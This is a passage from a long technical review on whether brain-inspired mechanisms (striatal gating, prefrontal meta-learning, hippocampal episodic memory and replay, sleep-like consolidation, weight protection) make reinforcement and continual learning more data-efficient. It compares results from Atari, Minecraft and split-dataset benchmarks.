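When the gate is 1, the input replaces the old content, and when it is 0, the old content stays. The striatum learns when to open each gate just as it learns other actions. If storing the digit leads to a reward several letters later, a dopamine-like signal strengthens the decision to store digits. On the task with digits and letters, the model compared favourably with a standard method, recurrent networks trained by backpropagation, but the task was small and designed to need this kind of memory.

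*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) describes a later model that also learns when to merge similar items in one stripe. In simulations, this let the model store more items with the same number of stripes, though somewhat less precisely.

The LSTM, the recurrent network compared with the CA3-like chains, has learned gates that control what enters its memory, what stays and what it outputs. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) note that LSTMs helped inspire the theory of striatal gating. The success of a network with learned gates is therefore not evidence that copying the striatum saves data.

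Transformers have no built-in gates, but they can develop something similar through ordinary training. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) trained a small transformer on a task that required it to track two "registers". Each item consisted of a register, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. For each one, the transformer had to judge whether the symbol matched the one currently in that register.

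In the network that Traylor and colleagues examined most closely, the keys acted as an input gate. Items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention in the second layer, and items marked "ignore" received 0.4%. The queries acted as an output gate, selecting the right register. To check that these parts controlled the answer, the researchers replaced only the keys of a stored item with the keys it would have had under an "ignore" instruction. The network's attention moved away from the item in every case.

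This took a lot of training, with 60 passes through 100,000 sequences of ten judgements each. Of 20 more networks trained the same way, five reached perfect accuracy and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Some of the imperfect ones apparently relied on a different strategy. Building the gates in might reduce the number of examples needed, but Traylor and colleagues didn't test that, or whether the learned gates would work with more registers or unfamiliar symbols.

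### Slow learning that produces a fast learner

All the learners described so far change their weights or values each time they learn something. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose a slower role for dopamine. They treat the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the striatum and thalamus as a recurrent network. In their theory, dopamine trains this network over many related tasks until it can learn a new one through its activity.

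In the simulations, the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed at each step. Its activity keeps a trace of these inputs until the task ends. A standard actor-critic algorithm slowly changes the weights to increase the total reward over whole tasks. A network gets more reward if it uses the first few outcomes to guide its later choices, so training favours weights that produce this behaviour. The researchers then freeze the weights and present new tasks, so any improvement within a task must come from the network's activity.

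An earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), tried this with pairs of levers, each with a randomly chosen probability of giving a reward. The network trained on 20,000 pairs with 100 pulls each, or two million pulls. With its weights frozen, it then collected more reward on new pairs than two widely used algorithms did, though less than the mathematically optimal strategy. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, it performed at chance.

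Much of the speed came from what the tasks had in common. Suppose that in every task one lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A single reward raises the chance that it has found the better lever from 50% to 90%. If the two levers could have any reward rates, unrelated to each other, one reward would raise the estimated rate for that lever from 1/2 to only 2/3, and would give no information about the other. Networks trained on linked levers learned to use the link, and then did worse on unlinked levers than networks trained on unlinked levers.

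The networks can also learn to explore. In one test with eleven levers, one lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the size of the eleventh's reward indicated which lever gave 5. Pulling the eleventh lever meant giving up some reward at first, because it gave 0.55 on average and the others averaged 1.4. The trained network pulled it once and then went straight to the best lever. A general-purpose algorithm can't do this unless someone programs in how to read the clue.

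Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that the network acts like an agent that knows a family of tasks but not which one it has been given, and that the network's activity represents a belief about which one it is. This explains why the network learns quickly within the family, where it only has to identify the task, and why it fails on tasks outside the family, which don't match any it has learned.

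### Signs of planning, and evidence from animals

Slow training can also produce something that resembles planning. In the "two-step task", one action usually leads to the first of two places and another to the second, but each leads to the other place 20% of the time. Suppose an animal chooses the first action, ends up in the second place by chance, and finds a reward there. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions will repeat the first action, whereas a planner will switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to the reward. The trained network of Wang and Kurth-Nelson switched, although the algorithm that had trained it could not plan. This only suggests that the network was planning, because simpler strategies that track which place currently gives rewards can produce the same choices.

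The theory also explains a puzzle in the dopamine recordings. When monkeys learn that one of two targets no longer gives a reward, their dopamine response to the other target changes before they have tried it again. In the simulations, the prediction errors change in the same way because the trained network supplies the predicted values and has learned that the two targets swap roles.

The strongest evidence from animals comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. Mice chose between two options whose chances of reward switched from time to time, and they got better at adapting over many sessions. Blocking a form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, impaired this gradual improvement. As the theory predicts, the same treatment did not stop expert mice from learning from one trial to the next. *Meta-learning is expressed through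 altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports systematic changes in prefrontal activity as rats learned a rule about food sources that run out and refill. These recordings fit the theory but do not show that the changes caused the learning. The paper describes the circuits behind meta-learning as poorly understood.

### Harlow's monkeys and the cost of preparation

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. After each choice, Harlow put the objects back in a random arrangement and the monkey chose again. After about six choices, he brought out two new objects. At first the monkeys needed many choices to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs, they were almost always right from the second choice on.

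Wang and Kurth-Nelson recreated the task with pictures on a simulated screen. The network had to look at a cross in the centre and then turn towards one of two pictures. It gained 1 point for the right picture and lost 1 point for the wrong one. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on pictures it had never seen. Its first choice with each new pair was a guess, but from the second trial on it was almost always right. By then it only had to find out which picture was the right one, and the first outcome was enough to show this, so the network repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss.

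The researchers prepared 50 networks by training each on 32 copies of the task in parallel. Only 14 networks (28%) reached top performance after about 100,000 problems per copy. That is about 3.2 million problems and up to 19 million choices per network.

The successful networks reached that level well before the end, a median of 4,875 problems after they first did better than chance. If that count is also per copy, the total is about 156,000 problems, hundreds of times the roughly 340 that Harlow's monkeys worked through. This comparison leaves out most of the time the networks spent learning to see and to look at the screen, which the monkeys could already do. It also doesn't measure how much the monkeys had already learned about objects and food.

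The preparation saves data overall only if enough new problems follow. For example, if it takes a million choices, and an unprepared learner needs 50 choices for each new pair where the prepared network needs one, the preparation saves data only after about 20,000 pairs. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) also reports that ordinary recurrent networks fail on some families of tasks. A recurrent hypernetwork, in which one network produces the weights of another, did well on them. The recurrent loop that the theory borrows from the prefrontal cortex is therefore not always enough in practice.

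### Comparison with in-context learning

A language model that learns in context behaves much like the network in Harlow's task. Both adapt without changing their weights, after gradient descent has trained them on a very large number of related problems. When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they described its in-context learning as a form of meta-learning.

However, the Harlow network is trained with rewards for its actions on tasks that its designers chose, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token, and its "tasks" are whatever patterns recur in the text. The Harlow network is also recurrent, so it has to compress its experience into a fixed number of units, while a transformer language model can access everything in its input.

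Work on transformers supports the theory's assumption that a learner needs the right mixture of tasks. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label images after seeing a few labelled examples. The transformers developed in-context learning when the training sequences contained clusters of related items and many rare classes. In their experiments, comparable recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop it.

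The resemblance makes it harder to credit the prefrontal cortex with an advantage in data efficiency. Wang and colleagues started from machine learning and proposed the link to dopamine later. They built on work by Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who had trained recurrent networks to learn new functions without changing their weights. Since ordinary language models already learn in context, adding a meta-learning loop to one can save data only if it does better than the loop produced by training on text.

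### A detailed model of the cortex and striatum

Most of these theories leave out nearly all the biology of real neurons. Pathak, Granger, Miller and colleagues included much more of it in *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code*. They connected small circuits of spiking neurons into a simulated cortex, striatum and brainstem. Another group of neurons releases acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that makes the model's choices more variable.

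The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories. At first the acetylcholine neurons made it try different responses. As it learned which responses were right, the cortex and striatum suppressed those neurons, and its choices became more consistent. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Brain Model Shows How Neurons Learn, and Where They Fail*, it learned at about the same pace as laboratory animals and almost as erratically. Its designers had not fitted it to any recordings from animals. Rhythms in its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised as it learned, which also happens in macaques.

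About 20% of the simulated neurons in one group were active before the model made mistakes. The researchers thought this was a quirk of the simulation until they checked older macaque recordings and found neurons that behaved the same way. A model that correctly predicts something nobody had looked for is better evidence about the brain than one that only reproduces known results.

The researchers wanted the model to learn like a monkey, including the monkey's mistakes and periods of slow learning, so it is not evidence that the model needs less data than a deep network. A model that mastered the categories in half as many trials would have matched the animals less closely, even though it was the better learner. Big Think's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* points out that artificial networks can do such tasks with simpler machinery that reveals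 little about how a brain does them. To compare data efficiency, researchers would have to give the model and a deep network the same dot patterns and the same earlier experience, then count how many trials each one needs.

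## Experiments on learning video games from little play

Atari games are a standard way to compare how much experience reinforcement learning agents need. Every game gives a score, a computer can count the frames, and different agents can play under the same rules. Researchers have used these games to test ideas linked to the hippocampus and striatum, including episodic control, replay and distributional learning.

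### How researchers count play

An Atari console produces 60 frames per second. Agents usually choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so they take 15 steps per second. The most common test of data efficiency, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, *Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). The professional player who set the reference scores practised each game for about as long.

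Points mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) gives the usual formula:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

In Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.7 points and the reference human scores 30.5. An agent that scores 370.6 points therefore has a normalised score of 1,281%. One result like this can raise the mean over 26 games by almost 50 percentage points, so many studies also report the median. Others use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs, ranked by score.

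### A table of best results

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned Lengyel and Dayan's idea of repeating remembered successes into an agent that plays from the screen. For every action, the agent keeps a table of situations and the highest total reward that ever followed that action there. After each game it goes back through its moves from last to first and updates the table:

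new entry = the larger of the old entry and the reward that followed this time

Each screen has 84 × 84 pixels, too many to store for millions of screens, so the agent multiplies the pixels by a fixed table of random numbers to get a list of 64 numbers. These lists roughly preserve how similar any two screens are. If the agent has seen exactly the same screen before, it uses the stored entry. Otherwise, it averages the entries of the 11 most similar screens.

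In all five Atari games tested, this agent learned faster at first than the deep Q-network (DQN) and two other standard agents. Some of those agents later overtook it in Q\*bert and River Raid. Atari games suit such a table because the same actions always have the same results, and each game began from one of only 30 positions. The agent found an exact match in its table for about 60% of its moves in Q\*bert and 50% in Ms. Pac-Man, but only 10% in Frostbite.

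To see whether the method depended on such repeats, Blundell and colleagues tested it in three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1% of situations matched exactly. In the simplest maze, where the agent collected apples, the method still found a good strategy quickly, though a standard actor-critic agent eventually found a better one. Neither the Atari games nor the mazes gave rewards by chance, so these tests did not reveal the table's tendency to overestimate values when rewards depend partly on chance.

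### Neural Episodic Control

Pritzel and colleagues replaced the random compression with a network that learns which details of the screen matter. Their agent, Neural Episodic Control, works as follows:

1. A convolutional network converts the screen into a list of numbers, the key.
2. For each possible action, the agent searches a separate memory of up to 500,000 entries for the 50 keys closest to the present one.
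3. It averages the values stored with those keys, giving closer keys more weight. The result is its estimate of the action's value.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move.
5. Once it knows the rewards from the next 100 steps, it adds them up with discounting, adds its discounted estimate for the situation it has reached, and writes the total into memory with the original key.
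6. Meanwhile, gradient descent slowly adjusts the network and the stored keys and values, using random samples from a replay buffer.

The weight of each neighbour in the third step is

weight = 1 ÷ (squared distance + 0.001)

and the agent divides each weight by their sum. Suppose that only two memories are close, with squared distances of 0.009 and 0.099. Their weights are 100 and 10, or shares of 91% and 9%. If the first memory has a value of 10 and the second a value of 0, the estimate is 9.1.

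A hundred steps last just under seven seconds, so a success can influence the agent's choices seconds after it happens. A DQN would have to replay the same moments many times to make a comparable change. Pritzel and colleagues compared the agents on 57 games, with these median human-normalised scores:

| Frames | Hours of play | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control |
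|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.6 | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 million | 46 | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 93 | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 185 | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

A negative score means the agent did worse than random play. Prioritised replay, which chooses stored moments by how much the agent could learn from them, led on median score by the time 40 million frames had been played. It already led on mean score at 20 million frames, with 165.2% against 121.5%.

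The agents differed in more than their memory. Neural Episodic Control carries rewards back across 100 steps at once, while a DQN carries them back one step at a time. But two other agents in the comparison also spread rewards quickly, and both had negative median scores at 1 million frames. Neural Episodic Control also learned from the real scores, while the DQN variants limited every reward to between −1 and 1. That limit hides the difference between small and large prizes in Ms. Pac-Man, but it has no effect in Pong and Boxing, where Neural Episodic Control also learned much faster. These comparisons are fairly good evidence that the memory itself sped up early learning, at least relative to the standard agents of 2017.

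The memory helped little when rewards were sparse, because the agent had to reach a reward before it could repeat the actions that led to it. The agent averaged 42 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where picking up the first key is worth 100.

### The striatum and hippocampus in one network

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, used the table of best results to train a DQN instead of to choose its actions. The network's estimate Q has to come close to two targets:

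loss = (Q − S)² + 0.1 × (Q − H)²

S is the DQN's usual target, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. H is the best total reward the agent remembers getting after taking the same action in the same situation. Lin and colleagues presented S as the striatum's contribution and H as the hippocampus's, but only H was new.

In the corridor of three rooms, the usual target for room A after one walk is still 0, while the remembered reward is 0.81. The estimate that minimises the loss is 0.1 × 0.81 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.07. This is far below the true value, but it is already enough to guide the agent toward the reward.

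After 40 million frames on 57 games, the hybrid had a median score of 92.8%, compared with 52.7% for the DQN and 83.3% for Neural Episodic Control. It also beat a DQN trained on five times as many frames, which reached 79.1%. But prioritised replay had already reached 89.0% with the same number of frames as the hybrid, so the gain over the best earlier agent was small. Much of the hybrid's mean score of 528.4% came from games in which situations often repeat, such as Video Pinball.

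Lin and colleagues also tested a version that used the total reward from the current game instead of the best total in memory. It did worse on the games they tried. This suggests that the memory did more than spread rewards faster, although the longer runs in this comparison used only one random seed.

### Two hours of play without a lookup table

The next large gains came from agents without an episodic table. In 2019 van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the settings of Rainbow, a DQN with six improvements, partly so that it trained more often on the data it had. After two hours of play, its median score on the 26 games was 18.9%. Neural Episodic Control had reached 16.7% after 4.6 hours, on a different set of games. Its early lead was probably due in part to the other agents being tuned for hundreds of hours of play.

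Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, Bigger Better Faster (BBF), went much further. It uses a larger network than the DQN and trains it on stored experience 32 times as often. To keep the network from fitting its early experience too closely, BBF periodically resets the final layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. The network also learns to predict its own future internal states, so it can learn even when no reward arrives. BBF's interquartile mean was 104.5%, slightly above human level.

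Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe an agent that learns to predict the game and plans with its predictions. These are the results on the 26 games after two hours of play:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned Rainbow (2019) | 19% | 35% | 2 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 49% | 112% | 9 of 25 reported |
| BBF (2023) | 92% | 225% | 12 |
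| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 129% | 243% | 15 |

"Human level" here means an average across games. EfficientZero V2 still scored 0 in Freeway, where the human scored 29.6, and about 100 in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks into an agent called MeanQ-BBF, which averages their value estimates to reduce random errors. MeanQ-BBF had an interquartile mean of 96%, compared with 84% for a single BBF and 72% for one BBF network enlarged to about the same total size as the five. To save computation, all three agents replayed stored experience a quarter as often as BBF's best published version. That version reached 104.5% with about four times the computation of the single BBF, while MeanQ-BBF used about eight times as much as the single BBF. Averaging several networks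 therefore helps, but replaying more often may give a similar gain with less computation.

All of these agents use replay, and none looks up past successes in an episodic table. The table may still be useful, because none of these studies tested Neural Episodic Control with the larger network and more frequent training that the newer agents had.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the games differ. Pritzel and colleagues used 57 games, while Atari 100k uses 26 that require little exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried BBF on 29 other games and found them considerably harder, though after two hours of play it still roughly matched a DQN trained for hundreds of hours. They repeated the test with "sticky actions", where the game ignores a quarter of the agent's choices and repeats its previous action, and the scores changed little. Such randomness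 would probably hurt a method that relies on a table of best results more.

Even scores for the same agent can differ between papers. Wang and colleagues list DreamerV3's scores as 31 in Breakout and 12,250 in Battle Zone, while *NASDAQ* (2026) lists them as 10 and 20,300, probably because DreamerV3's developers revised it between the two comparisons.

### Imagined experience

An agent that can predict what will happen in a game can practise without playing it. EfficientZero V2 converts each screen into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next state and reward for each action. Before acting, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions and picks one that leads to a high value.

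EfficientZero V2 also uses this search to revalue old memories. The replay buffer stores the rewards that followed each state, but the agent may have been playing badly at the time. The agent therefore simulates how it would continue from that state now and averages the values of those continuations. If they are worth 0.7 and 0.9, the state's new value is 0.8, even if the agent originally earned nothing. Early in training, the agent's predictions are too poor for this, so it relies on the recorded rewards, and later it still does so for recent memories. In tests on simulated robots, this mixture worked better than using the recorded rewards alone.

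DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Collecting diamonds requires a long series of tasks, including gathering wood and making an iron pickaxe. But training took 100 million steps, or nearly two months of continuous play, in a version of the game that made blocks easier to break.

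In 2025 Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to predict Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised only in its own simulation of the game, and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of its attempts at the real game. It needed no practice in the real game, but whether it learned from less data overall depends on whether the large amount of recorded human play is included.

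EfficientZero V2's scores are good evidence for planning with a learned model, but only weak evidence for copying a brain circuit. The program descends from MuZero, which plays board games and Atari, and its search method comes from computer Go. Imagined practice does resemble the forward replay that neuroscientists have recorded in the hippocampus, and planning is one of the functions of the prefrontal cortex.

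### How much replay helps

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992 as an engineering technique, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings from sleeping rats, so he cannot have drawn on their findings.

The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of play. A DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Each update uses 32 stored moments, so the agent uses each moment about eight times on average. BBF's ratio of 8 raises this to 256. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF's scores rose with the replay ratio, and that removing the resets or the prediction of future states lowered them considerably. Replay at this rate can greatly reduce the play an agent needs, but only if something stops the network from overfitting. This fits the theoretical result that too much replay of noisy memories makes a learner perform worse on new cases.

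Storing more experience doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer and the replay ratio separately. A larger buffer improved Rainbow but did little for a DQN. They traced the difference to multi-step learning, in which the agent adds up several real rewards before relying on its own estimate of later ones. A DQN with multi-step learning also benefited from a larger buffer.

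What the agent replays also matters. Prioritised replay picks a stored moment with a probability proportional to its prediction error, as *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) explains. This is simpler than the rule of gain times need, because it leaves out how often the agent expects to return to a situation. *Rainbow* (2017) tested prioritised replay by removing Rainbow's six improvements one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning caused the largest drops in the median score, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of 57 games.

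These results may not carry over to two hours of play. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which memories to replay, using simulated humanoid robots. Favouring recent memories helped a lot when the agent replayed each one only a few times, and hardly at all when it replayed them often. Prioritised replay followed a similar pattern. Rainbow trained as rarely as a DQN, whereas BBF uses each memory hundreds of times, so BBF may gain much less than Rainbow did from choosing memories carefully.

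The way an agent chooses which memories to replay can also make learning worse, because the agent needs variety as well as relevance. Korniak and colleagues compared three methods that chose equally recent memories on average. Mildly favoring new memories while still drawing on the whole buffer improved learning by 12.9% over random choice. Keeping only the newest 300,000 memories improved it by 4.6%, and a method that concentrated more narrowly on recent memories made it 41.4% worse.

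### Distributional learning

Another of Rainbow's six parts is distributional learning, the method with a parallel in the dopamine neurons of mice. It was the third most important part in the Rainbow ablation. Removing it lowered later scores but made no visible difference during the first 40 million frames, which is 185 hours of play and nearly a hundred times the budget of Atari 100k. There is therefore no sign in this experiment that distributional learning reduces the data needed for early learning.

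### Rewards for novelty

When a game gives almost no rewards, an agent can reward itself for finding something new. Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps an episodic memory of the current game and pays a bonus for situations unlike those in it. In simplified form,

bonus = 1 ÷ √(number of similar moments so far in this game)

The agent gets a bonus of 1 the first time it meets a given situation in a game, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The memory resets with each game, so the agent has a reason to explore again. A second measure increases the bonus for things the agent has rarely seen in any game.

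Never Give Up scored points in Pitfall!, where earlier agents without human help had usually earned none. Its successor, Agent57, was the first to beat the human reference score in all 57 games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of play. *GDI* (2021) criticises this scale. In 2022 Kapturowski and colleagues matched Agent57's result with 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. Episodic novelty helped solve games with sparse rewards, but the agents needed far more data than a person does.

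Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, examined when such bonuses help. They tested six networks on three small tasks, with two kinds of episodic bonus or none. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it, since each mistake sent it back to the start. Without a bonus, the five networks with memory succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. One kind of bonus raised the success rates of two of these networks by 40 and 46 percentage points, but added only 3 or 4 points for two older kinds of network. With the same bonus, the success rate of the network without memory fell from 6% to almost 0.

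In another task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction. The novelty bonus raised three networks from chance to about 90% or better. In a third task, where every agent saw the same sequence regardless of its actions, the bonus had no real effect. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave frequent rewards for progress along the invisible path, the bonus reduced the success of four of the five networks with memory. Novelty bonuses therefore help most when the agent has to look for information that the reward does not lead it to, and can remember what it finds. Each agent trained for 10 or 20 million steps, so the experiment tests which tasks the agents can learn more than whether they can learn from little play.

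### Episodic methods since 2025

Several recent papers on episodic control report large savings in data. *Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines an episodic table with a language model of 32 billion parameters. The language model describes each situation in words, chooses the actions when the agent explores, and determines when to consult the table. The researchers tested the method on text versions of five small grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions such as picking up an object or unlocking a door.

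After 70,000 frames, the agent unlocked the door 95% of the time. The best competitor, a language model trained by reward, managed 1%. That competitor did better at walking to an object, with 91% against 84%. Yang and colleagues also added an older kind of episodic memory, modelled on the 2018 hybrid, to a standard agent without a language model:

| Task | Standard agent | With older episodic memory | Agentic Episodic Control |
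|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 13% | 24% | 84% |
| Pick up an object | 1% | 4% | 45% |
| Find an object in several rooms | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Unlock a door | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The older memory helped only a little, so most of the difference probably comes from the language model. Storing the raw text of each situation instead of the model's description lowered success at going to an object from 83% to 49%. But consulting the table only at important moments worked better than consulting it at every step, which suggests that how an agent uses its memory also matters. The 70,000 frames do not include the enormous amount of text the language model had already learned from.

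In *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026), a simulated robot stores the last moments before each fall or collision rather than its successes. At every step it considers several possible actions, recalls the worst outcomes from similar situations, and favours the action that least resembles them and has the lowest estimated risk.

Miao added this memory to three standard algorithms and tested each on four simulated bodies. The memory improved data efficiency by 33% on average, with gains from 2% to 62%. Between 200,000 and 300,000 steps of training, humanoid robots using CrossQ, the most recent of the three algorithms, lasted an average of 829 steps with the memory and 431 without it.

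This is stronger evidence for episodic memory than a comparison with an old DQN, because each algorithm was tested with and without the memory, and CrossQ dates from 2024. However, Miao tuned the memory's settings for each algorithm and task, while the standard algorithms kept the best settings from their original papers. An older episodic method, which remembers successes, had a lower peak score than a standard algorithm without episodic memory on three of the four robot bodies. Early in training a robot falls often and rarely succeeds, so a memory of failures may be useful sooner.

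## Experiments on learning tasks one after another

The Atari agents described above train a separate network for each game. If a single network learned all 26 games in turn, catastrophic interference would make it forget the earlier ones, and it would need retraining on the old data to recover. A network that learns ten tasks and goes back over all the earlier data each time a new task arrives works through 55 tasks' worth of data instead of ten, and it has to collect again any data it did not store. Continual learning means learning tasks one after another while retaining the earlier ones. Many methods for it borrow from the brain, which does this fairly well.

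### How the tests work

Researchers usually divide the classes of an existing dataset into tasks. In Split MNIST, a network learns to tell two of the ten handwritten digits apart, then another two, and so on through five tasks. During each task it sees only that task's images. After the last task, the researchers test it on all ten digits and average its accuracy over the tasks.

The difficulty of learning tasks one after another depends on what information the network has during the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases. In task-incremental learning, the test identifies the task each image comes from, so the network only has to choose between that task's digits, such as 2 and 3. In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among all ten digits, although it may never have trained on a 1 and a 2 together.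 In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a program learns to drive in different kinds of weather.

Two ordinary networks provide the lower and upper bounds for scores. The first trains on the tasks in order without any protection against forgetting, and the second trains on all the data at once. In class-incremental Split MNIST, they score 19.9% and 98.2%. The first network scores close to 20% because it answers almost everything with one of the last two digits it learned.

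The researchers compared several methods on this test and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks. Elastic weight consolidation protects important weights, while the replay methods mix old material into the new:

| Method | MNIST, task known | MNIST, task unknown | CIFAR-100, task known | CIFAR-100, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 7.7% |
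| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Generated replay | 99.5% | 90.4% | 71.4% | 9.7% |
| Brain-inspired generated replay | 99.6% | 94.4% | 79.1% | 25.8% |
| Stored replay | 99.0% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 49.8% |

Nearly every method looks good when the network knows the task, so a high score in that setting says little.

### Replay from a store

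Stored replay follows the theory of complementary learning systems most directly. In this comparison, the program kept 100 images per class, which is 1.7% of the training images in MNIST but 20% in CIFAR-100.

More elaborate ways of using the same stored images often did worse than simply training on them again. A-GEM, for example, uses them only to block changes that would increase the error on old tasks. It scored 65.1% on class-incremental Split MNIST, against 88.8% for training on the stored images again.

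### Replay that the network generates

Privacy rules may forbid a program to keep old data, and the brain probably doesn't store exact copies of what it has seen. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, therefore studied replay of data generated by a network. In the standard version, a second network, the generator, learns to produce images like those in the training data. When a new task begins, the generator produces imitations of the digits from earlier tasks, and the existing classifier labels them. Both networks then train on the imitations together with the new images.

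The network needed very little of this replay. With one generated image for every 128 new ones, it still outperformed every method without replay on class-incremental Split MNIST. Using a tiny generator that produced poor imitations lowered accuracy only moderately. But when the researchers reset the classifier before each task, so that it had to relearn the old digits from scratch, this amount of replay no longer worked well. Keeping a skill therefore takes much less replayed data than learning it from scratch.

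Standard generated replay failed on photographs, because the imitations were too poor. The researchers made four changes modelled on the brain:

- They built the generator into the classifier as feedback connections, since the hippocampus sits at the top of the brain's visual hierarchy and is not a separate system beside it.
- They let the network choose which class to replay.
- They switched off a different set of units for each class while it generated.
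- They replayed the activity of the network's inner layers instead of pixels, much as people can picture a scene without activating the retina.

Together, these changes raised class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 9.7% to 25.8% in the later comparison. Replaying inner activity helped most. It depended on early layers that the researchers had trained on another set of photographs, CIFAR-10, and then frozen. The competing methods had the same advantage.

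Another method in the 2022 comparison got better results from generative models without using replay. It learned a separate model for each class and chose the class whose model fitted the image best. It scored 46.8% on CIFAR-100, close to the upper bound.

### A sleep-like phase

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, modelled a kind of consolidation that may not need the hippocampus at all. Some skills seem to settle during REM sleep, the phase with the most vivid dreams, without its help. After each task, their program puts the network through an offline phase:

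1. Every unit becomes all-or-nothing, like a neuron that either fires or stays silent.
2. The network receives random noise, in which each pixel lights up about as often as it did in all earlier training images.
3. A connection grows stronger if the sending unit and then the receiving unit fire. It grows weaker if the receiving unit fires while the sending unit is silent.

This phase uses no labels and no old images, only the average brightness of each pixel. Tadros and colleagues compared it with replaying a small stored sample, 0.75% of the old data:

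| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Sleep-like phase | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Small stored sample | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Stored sample and sleep-like phase | 86.5% | 58.2% |
| All data at once | 98.0% | 72.4% |

Since the noise contained no individual memories, most of the recovered accuracy must have come from information still present in the weights. Seemingly complete forgetting can therefore be partly due to the network failing to use information it still has. On a dataset of bird photographs split into two tasks, the sleep-like phase raised accuracy on the first task from 5% to 63%, but it also lowered accuracy on the second from 95% to 45%.

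Like sleep, orthogonal weight modification does not need old images. It steers weight changes away from the input patterns that earlier tasks used, and it reached 77.0% on MNIST but only 34.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Protecting important weights

Synapses can become harder to change after they have taken part in learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into elastic weight consolidation. After each task, the program estimates how much each weight matters to that task. It then adds a penalty to the loss for the next one, which in simplified form is

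loss = error on the new task + strength × sum of importance × (weight − old weight)²

In the earlier example with two weights, this penalty produces a compromise that gets neither answer exactly right. The network has learned that (1, 1) should give 1, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and now has to learn that (1, 0) should give 0. Both weights mattered equally to the first example. If the importance of each weight and the strength of the penalty are both 1, the first weight settles at 0.25, halfway between its old value and the 0 that the new example calls for. The network then gives 0.75 instead of 1 and 0.25 instead of 0. The weights (0, 1) would give both answers correctly, but the penalty treats each weight separately and ignores that a rise in one can make up for a fall in the other.

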